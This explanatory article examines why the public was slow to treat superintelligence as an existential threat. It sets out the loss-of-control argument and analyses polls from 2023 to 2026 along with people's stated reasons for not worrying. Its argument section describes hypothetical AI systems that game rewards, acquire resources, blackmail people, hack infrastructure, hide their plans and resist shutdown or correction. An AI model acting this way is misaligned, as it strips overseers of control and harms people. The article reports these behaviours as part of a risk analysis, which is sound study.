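# Why the public has been slow to treat superintelligence as an existential threat

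## Superintelligence, human extinction and the claim of slow public concern

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Since the mid-twentieth century, some mathematicians and philosophers have warned that such a machine might escape human control, and many AI researchers now think it could kill everyone. For most of that time, the public paid the warning little attention. When pollsters asked an open-ended question about what might wipe out humanity, few people mentioned AI, and even fewer put it among the problems that mattered most to them. Stated concern rose sharply in 2026, so the question of why people were slow to worry is now partly historical.

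### Definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on or whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can achieve things no individual could but are worse than a single human brain at many other tasks, such as holding a conversation.

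Other definitions are more or less demanding. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that there is no single standard definition. Bourgon defines superintelligence as a system better at every cognitive task than any human, and probably than all humans combined. Artificial general intelligence is a less demanding standard, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes as the ability to perform well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. Pollsters who ask only about "AI" may collect opinions on any of these, or on current chatbots.

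An existential threat is something that could kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) includes two outcomes besides extinction: a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a civilisation that survives in a terrible form with no way out. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, uses the term as shorthand that also covers disasters that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, since one of those might lead to the other outcomes.

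Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a consensus review of the research, similarly defines it as a situation in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. No definition is generally accepted, however. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions in laws, policy documents and papers and found that they differ on basic points. Some refer to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some also treat the loss as close to irreversible, while others do not.

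Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale for loss of control, based on how badly an event affects people and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it, perhaps with great effort and expense. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; their example is human extinction. A person can therefore expect AI systems to escape human control, even disastrously, without expecting them to kill everyone.

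In misuse, unlike loss of control, a person intends the harm. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies hypothetical scenarios in which nearly all humans die according to who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI system itself or no one. Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because someone might deliberately build or instruct a system to escape oversight.

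Nielsen's example of misuse is a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. In that scenario, the machine does exactly what its user wants. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power such systems give to whoever controls them, and that many people who find a rogue machine implausible wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. This also matters when interpreting polls, because a respondent who thinks AI could end humanity may be thinking of terrorists rather than a rogue machine.

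### The case for extinction risk

Loss of control is nonetheless the more prominent concern in the literature. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI, where both work, makes it more briefly in *The Problem*. The core argument has four steps.

1. AI systems become more capable than people. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human in three days. Systems able to do AI research might also speed up their own improvement, a feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion".

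2. Their goals may differ from ours. Developers do not write a goal into a modern AI system line by line. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and high scores can conceal the wrong aim. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing: Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington research institute, describes a game-playing agent that collected points by going in circles instead of finishing the race. Sometimes the reward is right and the system learns the wrong lesson from it. Researchers trained one agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

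3. They gain the means to act. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to acquire them whatever it was pursuing. It could begin without a body. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) lists paying people, blackmailing them and breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure, with control of robots coming later. People might also hand over access themselves, because wide permissions make a system more useful and competitors are already granting them.

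4. People cannot correct them. A system is less likely to reach its goal if people shut it down or give it a different one, so preventing both becomes part of pursuing the goal. On MIRI's account this requires no instinct for survival, only competence and persistence. A system that outthinks its overseers could hide its plans until resistance was safe, and developers who normally learn from failures might not get a second attempt.

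A superintelligence could cause human extinction without malice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity's position to that of orangutans, whose forests are destroyed because people want the land, though most people wish the animals no harm. They do not claim to know how extinction would happen. They argue that we can be sure a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity without knowing how, just as a spectator can be sure that a strong chess program will beat a human opponent without being able to predict its moves.

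*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out a longer version by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which the necessary capabilities arrive before 2070 and the permanent disempowerment of humanity is a separate step from the catastrophe itself. In any version, every step must hold, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps in the shorter version a 70 percent chance, supposing that the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 24 percent for all four. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively, which requires near certainty at every step. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called 10 percent within 20 years a reasonable number and on another occasion put the risk above 50 percent.

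Critics dispute every step of this argument. Brookings argued in July 2025 that general intelligence was remote, and cited a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. AI progress since then has weakened that objection. Some critics regard AI systems as tools with no purposes of their own, and expect developers to keep them that way. Others doubt that people would ever cede much power to machines. Critics also expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, or operators to turn the system off. Even someone who accepts the other steps can doubt that losing control would lead to extinction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion ranges from finding such scenarios implausible to finding them likely enough, given the stakes, to deserve attention.

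### Public warnings from 1951 to 2025

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, expected machines to take control at some stage. Nine years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) complained in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers because they assumed that a machine must remain subject to its makers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide readership and became a best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments.

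The CAIS statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. No leader of Meta had signed.

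The statement was deliberately short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes its preamble, which explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might remove that obstacle. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". The statement also commits its signatories to little, because it gives no probability of extinction and no account of how it would happen. A scientist who feared only AI-designed pathogens could sign it as readily as one who feared loss of control. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made a much stronger prediction in their best-seller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

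### Five meanings of "slow to worry"

A person who is slow to worry may not have heard of the danger, may not believe in it, may not feel worried about it, may rank it below other problems, or may do nothing about it. The same person can be slow in some of these ways but not others. A fifty-year-old nurse, for example, might answer a pollster's questions as follows.

| What the pollster wants to know | Question | The nurse's answer |
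|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard experts warn that AI could cause human extinction? | Yes, on the radio |
| Belief | How likely is it this century? | Perhaps one chance in ten |
| Feeling | How often do you worry about it? | Hardly ever |
| Rank | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Rents and hospital staffing |
| Action | Have you done anything about the risk from AI? | No |

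This nurse believes there is a one in ten chance of everyone dying, yet does not list AI among the problems they name. A newspaper could describe the nurse as alarmed or indifferent, depending on which row it printed. Researchers call the rank a person gives an issue its salience, which can stay low even when the person thinks the risk is high.

The form of the question also matters. When a pollster asks whether AI might cause extinction and the nurse expresses worry, that is prompted concern, because the question supplied the idea. If the pollster instead asked an open-ended question about what might cause human extinction, the nurse might write down nuclear war and a pandemic without thinking of AI. The nurse would then lack unprompted awareness, despite having heard the warning on the radio.

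Much of the apparent disagreement about public concern comes from failing to separate belief in the danger from priority and action. The Center for AI Safety could cite a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, while MIRI described the voting public as caught "flat-footed". Both can be right if people believed in the danger but did not make it a priority or act on it.

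In *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, describes the subject as hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on. Drawing on its campaigning experience, the group believes that most people who learn about the risk carry on as if they had learned nothing. It supports this with general findings in psychology, not a survey of people who had heard the argument.

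### Three explanations

The first explanation is that the threat is intangible. A superintelligence has no body, no familiar image and no precedent, so people find it hard to picture. The second is that people treat superintelligence as a second-order risk, which can mean that the harm is indirect, comes later or ranks behind other problems. The third is the switch intuition, the belief that people could stop a dangerous AI by turning it off.

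All three also appear outside opinion research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has a section headed "AI Has No Body", Brookings urges policymakers to focus mostly on more urgent AI harms, and Nielsen lists "We can simply turn them off" among the standard sceptical replies.

These explanations do not all account for the same kind of slowness. Someone who trusts the off switch rejects the fourth step of the argument, and so has a reason not to believe it. People can put other problems first without doubting the argument, which would fit the nurse, who takes the danger seriously but still answers with rents. Difficulty in picturing the threat might explain why people feel little about it, or why they do not mention AI when asked open questions. A poll that measures only belief therefore cannot show whether people rank the danger low because other problems seem more pressing.

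## How many people think AI could end humanity

In April 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, 46 percent in all. The same month, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies public awareness of the danger, asked about 300 Americans to name three events that might cause human extinction. Twelve percent mentioned AI.

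Over the next three years, prompted concern (the first figure) hardly changed, while unprompted awareness (the second) almost tripled.

### When the question names AI

YouGov's first poll drew criticism because of the questions that preceded the one about extinction. Respondents had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence and had read a quotation from the open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April 2023. This time it put neither question first, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let respondents say that a cause was impossible. Ten percent said AI could not cause extinction and skipped the question about concern. The share who were concerned was still 46 percent, so the earlier questions and the lack of an "impossible" option had done little to inflate the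 first poll's result.

Concern on the same question later fell and then recovered. YouGov (2023) found that 43 percent of 1,989 adults were concerned that November. Around the start of December 2024, the figure was 36 percent of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov then recorded 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll that ended on 2 April, found 45 percent of 1,099 citizens concerned. Concern among people asked directly was therefore about the same as three years earlier, despite rapid progress in AI.

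General unease about AI followed a different trend. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share answering "more concerned" rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, and was 52 percent again in June 2026. People can give that answer because they worry about jobs, privacy or schoolwork, so it is a poor measure of how many think AI could cause human extinction.

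Pollsters who ask how likely AI is to end humanity, instead of how concerned people are, have sometimes found that a majority consider it likely. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 percent said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63 percent expected AI to advance beyond human control. Some respondents apparently expected humans to lose control of AI without being destroyed by it.

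### The polls of September 2026

Three national polls followed within weeks of one another in September 2026, after a run of public warnings and incidents.

Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, another 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These groups total 63 percent, but the total falls to 37 percent without those who called the risk moderate. Landymore (2026) reported the poll for the technology site Futurism under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, which went further than the poll question, since respondents were asked how large the risk was, not whether they were afraid.

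CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Such harm could range from a few deaths to billions, so this result is not an estimate of how many expect extinction.

The highest figure came at the end of the month in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 38 percent of adults were very concerned, and 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Fourteen percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all.

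YouGov found 45 percent of respondents concerned in April, and Quinnipiac found 73 percent in September, but part of that 28-point gap comes from differences between the polls. Eighteen percent of YouGov's respondents said they were not sure, while only about 2 percent of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Without those people, concern was 54 percent in April and 74 percent in September. Quinnipiac's milder wording may explain some of the remaining 20 points, since a person can think AI might "potentially threaten" human survival without expecting it to end the human race.

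Still, some of the rise was real. Figures from YouGov's own question were also higher in September, at least among liberals, and answers to the observatory's open question had already shown an increase.

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose the humans and 33 percent the agents. Much of the concern in these polls may therefore be about misuse.

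### When the question does not name AI

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans its open question five times, each time recruiting about 300 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants list three events that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, ordered from most to least probable. The observatory counts participants as aware if they write "AI" or a similar term, including "robots" and "computers" but not "technology".

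The table sets the observatory's results beside YouGov's.

| Date | Concerned when asked about AI (YouGov) | Named AI without a prompt (Existential Risk Observatory) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | | 7% |
| April 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| April 2024 | | 15% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | |
| December 2025 | | 24% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | |
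| Summer 2026 | | 34% |

In a sample of 300, chance alone can shift a result of 34 percent by about five points either way. The rise from 12 to 15 percent is too small to mean much on its own, but the last two rises, of nine and ten points, are larger than chance would easily produce. There are also other sources of error. The observatory calls its method rough, notes that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and trusts the direction of the series more than the latest figure.

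Readers of the December 2025 results also objected that a participant who knew the argument about AI well, but thought three other disasters more probable, would be counted as unaware. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that this should seldom matter, because few people seriously worry about three other causes of extinction. A larger British survey gives reason to doubt that. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults for the three things most likely to lead to extinction in the next 100 years, and most named three. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 58 percent of British adults would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, and 37 percent pandemics.

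In that survey, 9 percent named AI, slightly fewer than named natural disasters and far fewer than the 25 percent who named asteroids and other cosmic events. When YouGov had given British respondents a list of causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17 percent chose AI.

People choosing from YouGov's list picked about two causes each, while nearly all of Rethink Priorities' respondents wrote down three, so most causes should have scored higher on the open question. Climate change did, with 58 percent against 38, but AI scored lower. Rethink Priorities offers two speculative explanations. People may not think of extinction from AI until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, a fear that seeing it on a list removes. The second explanation matters for any account of public slowness, because it would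 mean that some people are aware of the risk but embarrassed to mention it.

American figures show a different pattern. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, *Artificial Intelligence*, 16 percent of 1,128 citizens picked "robots / artificial intelligence" from a list of causes, while 55 percent picked nuclear war. Four months later, 24 percent of the observatory's participants named AI without being given a list. The most likely reason is that the samples differ. YouGov weights its panel to resemble the adult population, and people who answer studies on Prolific may well follow technology more closely than most. If so, the observatory's percentages are too high for the country as a whole, though the trend could still be right.

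### One month, six results

April 2023 is the best month for seeing how the form of a question affects the answers, because three organisations were polling at the same time. On 14 April, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults, partly to check whether YouGov's result would hold with different questions.

| What respondents said in April 2023 | Share | Pollster |
|---|---|---|
| They were concerned that AI would end the human race | 46% | YouGov |
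| AI was at least somewhat likely to end it, with no deadline given | 44% | YouGov |
| Extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI was one of the three most probable causes, with no prompt | 12% | Existential Risk Observatory |
| Extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI was the single most likely cause, from a list | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

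If 100 people had answered both YouGov's question about concern and the observatory's open question, 46 would have expressed concern about AI and 12 would have written it down unprompted. At least 34 would therefore have been concerned when asked but would not have raised AI themselves. The samples differ, so 34 is only an illustration, but no plausible correction would make the group small.

Differences in time frame explain part of the spread between polls. When asked about the next 10 years, 9 percent thought extinction at least moderately likely, and when asked about the next 50, 22 percent did. YouGov set no time limit and got 44 percent, although its figure also counted people who answered "somewhat likely" rather than starting at "moderately likely." The share also rose with the time frame when YouGov asked about the end of humanity from any cause. Eighteen percent thought it at least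 somewhat likely within a decade, and 51 percent within a millennium.

People can also be concerned about extinction without expecting it. When a survey asks how concerned they are "about the possibility" of extinction, they can take the question to mean how worried they are given how likely they think it is, or how bad they think it would be. A respondent who puts the chance at one in a thousand can honestly answer "very concerned" in the second sense. In an earlier American survey that Rethink Priorities describes, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1 percent, and the median was about 15 percent. People can also consider an event likely without being concerned about it. In April 2023, 62 percent of Americans told YouGov that an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about one.

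Simply naming a possible cause of human extinction raises concern about it. YouGov first asked respondents how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without mentioning any particular danger, and 43 percent were concerned. When asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66 percent of the same sample expressed concern. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending, so at least 23 percent of respondents answered inconsistently. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific scenario more probable than the general case that includes it.

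YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked 2,177 citizens in February whether they were concerned that an unnamed "technology" would cause the end of the human race. Forty-one percent were concerned, compared with 45 percent a month later, when the question specified AI. Chance could account for the difference. The results suggest that the word "AI" adds little once a question has linked technology to extinction, which an open question does not do.

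Poll results also depend on the answer options. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, so a poll that asks whether they agree or disagree that AI threatens humanity will usually find more believers than one that offers a range from "impossible" to "very likely".

### Politics and age

For most of the period, people's answers varied little by political party. Using data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which produces the podcast of the same name, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Together, the demographic traits in its model explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern between people.

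According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, going from 45 percent to 44. The 19-point increase among liberals is large, given that the figure for the country as a whole had been flat for three years.

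Most of the gap probably opened after spring 2026. In YouGov's poll of March and April 2026, 52 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of independents were concerned, and the difference between Democrats and Republicans was within the margin of error. Party and ideology differ, so the comparison with September is rough. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) compares parties, but on a broader question. Between 18 and 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks from AI very serious.

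Many conservatives were still concerned, however. In the Politico poll, 60 percent of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. The Express Tribune notes that Trump had played down such fears, so most of his own voters disagreed with him on this.

The format of a question can change which party appears more worried about AI. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 18 percent of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. But 56 percent of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans, so Republicans had more choices left for other causes. Rethink Priorities suspected the same effect in Britain, where voters for the right-wing Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI and were much less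 likely than others to name climate change.

In April 2023, 60 percent of American adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Three years later, YouGov found 43 percent concerned in the younger group and 44 percent in the older one. The groups are small, at 283 and 209 people in the later poll, but chance is unlikely to explain the loss of a 30-point gap. The overall figure stayed at about 45 percent because the young became less worried while the old became more so. Any explanation that attributes the public's slowness to become concerned to something permanent in human psychology has to allow for these shifts.

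### Outside the United States

Most polling on extinction is American, but the few polls from other rich countries show similar results. When the Existential Risk Observatory first put its open question to people in the Netherlands, about 11 percent named AI, compared with 7 percent in the United States. Britain's figure was 9 percent in the summer of 2024, below the observatory's 15 percent for the United States that April, but only the British sample was weighted. When YouGov asked people to choose from lists, about 17 percent chose AI in Britain in 2023 and 16 percent did in the United States in 2025.

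Larger differences appear between countries further afield, although on broader questions. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys by a research centre on AI governance, reports that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Optimism about AI does not rule out fear of what it might eventually do. The review also found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic and can also be more concerned. These general attitudes therefore do not show how many people in China or India think AI could end humanity.

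### In what sense the public was slow

In the years these polls cover, the public was not slow to believe that AI could end humanity. In April 2023, before the CAIS statement appeared, 44 percent of Americans thought this at least somewhat likely, and one sentence from a pollster was enough to persuade them. It is harder to say whether the public was slower in earlier decades. The observatory's series starts in December 2022 and YouGov's in April 2023, so neither shows how people regarded the warnings of Turing, Wiener or Bostrom when they were new.

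The belief was weakly held, though. Fewer people agreed when pollsters attached a date, and agreement fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024. The belief also had little effect on how people felt from day to day. In Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, 72 percent of adults worried about AI little or not at all, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. This is consistent with YouGov's 46 percent, since people can express concern in a poll but hardly ever worry.

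Unprompted awareness of AI as an extinction risk grew slowly. At the end of 2022, 93 percent of the observatory's participants did not mention AI when asked for three ways humanity could die out, including some who could not think of three. Three years later, after the open letter, the CAIS statement and a best-selling book, 76 percent still did not mention it. That share fell to 66 percent by the summer of 2026, dropping as much since the previous winter as it had in the year and a half before that. The September 2026 polls recorded stated concern but did not measure whether people did anything differently afterwards.

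Between 2023 and 2025, a large group of people thought the danger was real as soon as someone mentioned it, but did not think of it on their own. Their behaviour, then, is the main thing to explain.

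## The reasons people give for not worrying

In 2023, Rethink Priorities showed the CAIS statement to 1,101 Americans, asked whether they agreed, and had them briefly explain why in their own words. Its analysis of the explanations from the 342 who disagreed, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, is the most direct evidence of why people reject or discount the warning.

From a separate poll of 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 26 percent of Americans disagreed with the statement, 59 percent agreed and 12 percent were neutral.

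### Why 342 people disagreed

Participants came from Prolific, and none had taken part in the organisation's earlier surveys about AI. The median age of those who disagreed was 30. Rethink Priorities did not weight the results, so the percentages describe these 342 people rather than the whole country.

One researcher sorted the answers into themes and a second checked the sorting. An answer could count towards several themes. They counted only what people stated explicitly, so a respondent who wrote only that AI was "nothing to worry about" would not count as denying that it could cause extinction.

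| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% | 123 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it is not sentient | 5% | 17 |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
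| AI has no physical form | 0.6% | 2 |

About half of those who disagreed wrote that something else mattered more, that AI was not a threat yet, or both; 7.9 percent gave both reasons. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to transcribe text messages reliably, and concluded that the danger was not close. A third had written a research paper in 1984 on how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had gone by.

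These answers support the view that people treat superintelligence as a second-order risk, one that ranks behind other problems or comes later. Many respondents assumed that a system unable to cause extinction today was no concern today. Rethink Priorities notes that this conclusion requires further assumptions, such as that people would have time to respond once the danger was near.

The second most common theme is less informative, because many of these respondents simply asserted that AI would not cause extinction. Some were worried about other harms, including one who thought governments using AI against their own people were a greater danger than a rogue machine.

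About 30 people wrote that AI would stay under human control. Most of them thought AI was controllable by nature because people program it, while a smaller number trusted regulation. Rethink Priorities published ten of the answers, and only one mentions turning the machine off. Its writer admitted to not fully understanding AI, and asked why "the computer running the supposed dangerous AI cannot just be shut off". The specific belief that people could switch AI off was therefore rarer than the general belief that people control what they build.

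Only two people mentioned AI's lack of a body. One could not see how AI would cause extinction without one, and the other thought a takeover would require someone to give AI a physical presence. Given the sample size, the true share of people who would mention this could be somewhat higher, but probably not much above 2 percent.

### Younger and older objectors

Among respondents younger than the median age, 43.3 percent wrote that other problems were more important, compared with 27.8 percent of older respondents. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not predicted it and recommend confirming it in a bigger sample. They suggest the gap makes sense because many of these answers concerned climate change or other progressive causes. Older respondents were more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction (28.4 percent, compared with 19.1 percent of younger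 ones), but that difference could more easily be due to chance.

The gap may help explain why two 2023 polls seem to conflict about young people. In April, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to tell YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Yet in June, Rethink Priorities found that disagreement with the CAIS statement was highest among people aged 18 to 24. A young person could sincerely give both answers if they believed that AI might end humanity but that climate change would do its damage first.

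### How the wording affected the answers

The two most common objections are responses to words in the statement itself. It calls AI risk a "priority alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and many respondents replied that AI was not as bad as either. Others rejected the word "extinction". Nothing in the statement would lead a reader to think about off switches or bodies, so the wording may explain part of the difference between 36 percent and 0.6 percent.

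The statement's wording is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Climate change came up particularly often, though the statement does not mention it, and a fifth of those who disagreed brought up timing, though the statement gives no date. If the wording had been different, timing and how AI ranks against other risks would probably still have been common reasons, though not necessarily in the same proportions.

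Disagreeing with the statement is also different from not worrying. Rethink Priorities notes that someone might reject the comparison with nuclear war and still support action to reduce the risk from AI. In the June poll, 59 percent of adults agreed with the statement and 68 percent worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all, so at least 27 percent must have done both. That group was at least as large as the 26 percent who disagreed.

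These people's reasons for not worrying are largely unknown. Rethink Priorities did not categorize the answers of people who agreed, and it reports that many of them only repeated that AI was a risk.

### Open-ended surveys in 2025

The largest later surveys with open-ended questions asked mainly about people's worries, so they do not replicate the 2023 study, but they show which concerns people think of before they think of extinction.

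In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults to rate the risks of AI for society. Fifty-seven percent called them high or very high, and 6 percent called them low or very low (*Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, 2025). Pew then asked half the sample for the main reason behind their rating. Only 119 people in that half had rated the risks as low, too few for Pew to analyse, so Pew has not published their answers, which are the closest to those of 2023.

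The 1,515 people who had rated the risks as high gave these main reasons.

| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high (Pew, June 2025) | Share |
|---|---|
| It erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| It makes information less accurate | 18% |
| People may be unable to control it | 17% |
| People will use it for bad purposes | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |

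Pew's published list has no category for extinction. The closest is "AI taking over", which makes up about half of the answers on control. Nine percent of those who rated the risks as high gave "AI taking over" as their main reason, or about 5 percent of all adults. Some other answers on control were about government. For example, one man in his sixties feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI. Because Pew asked for a main reason, people who feared extinction but thought another harm more pressing would not show up in these figures.

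The problems that ranked above extinction also differed. In 2023, respondents compared AI with climate change, war and pandemics. Pew asked only about AI, and most people who saw high risks still thought first of mental laziness, false information or crime. So a person can be very worried about AI and still rank extinction low among its risks.

Coding open-ended answers into categories can also hide what people wrote. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours in an interview that a "notable share" of the open-ended answers mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Pew's categories do not include films, so the published percentages do not reflect these mentions. In the 2023 study, people who mentioned films usually did so to dismiss the danger or the people who feared it. Yam, by contrast, thought the films had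 primed Americans to be wary of AI.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* comes closer to addressing why people are not worried. In December 2025, Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, interview 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. Claude asked them how AI might develop in ways that went against what they valued, then sorted the answers by concern. Each person could raise several. Existential risk, a category that included uncontrollable or misaligned AI as well as extinction, came up in 6.7 percent of interviews, compared with 26.7 percent for unreliable AI answers and 22.3 percent for jobs and the economy.

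About 11 percent had no concerns. They tended to see AI as a neutral tool, like electricity or the internet, or to trust that people would adapt and solve any problems it caused. The first view resembles the belief in human control from the 2023 study, which has no separate category for trust in adaptation. The share with no concerns was 18 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 8 percent in North America. All the participants already used Claude, and the interviewer asked about their hopes first, so the general public would probably have had more concerns.

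### Do the reasons from 2023 still apply?

Public opinion has changed a great deal since Rethink Priorities collected its answers in 2023. The quarter of Americans who told the Quinnipiac University Poll in September 2026 that they were not concerned about human survival may have different reasons. Progress in AI most directly undermines the answer "not yet", and people who judged the technology by Siri have since had access to better systems.

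The age difference may be out of date as well. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023. Among people 65 and over, the figure hardly changed, from 61 percent to 59. YouGov found that young people's concern about AI ending the human race fell over roughly the same period.

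Young people may have become less worried about extinction, even as they grew warier of AI, because nearer harms took up more of their attention. In 2026, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 percent two years earlier. If so, the "other priorities" people cite now include other effects of AI. The surveys did not ask young people why their views had changed, so this is a guess.

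### Stated reasons and actual causes

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot report what shapes their judgments. A nurse who ranks rents and hospital staffing ahead of AI might write that those problems are more urgent. That may be why the nurse worries so little about AI. But the nurse might write the same answer after finding extinction by AI hard to picture, feeling nothing as a result, and looking for a sensible reason only when a researcher asked for one.

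Rethink Priorities gives this warning about its own results. It adds that a person may have several reasons for disagreeing, each sufficient on its own, so answering the one they wrote down would not change their mind. Someone who says "not yet" might learn that the danger was close and then say that people will always control their machines.

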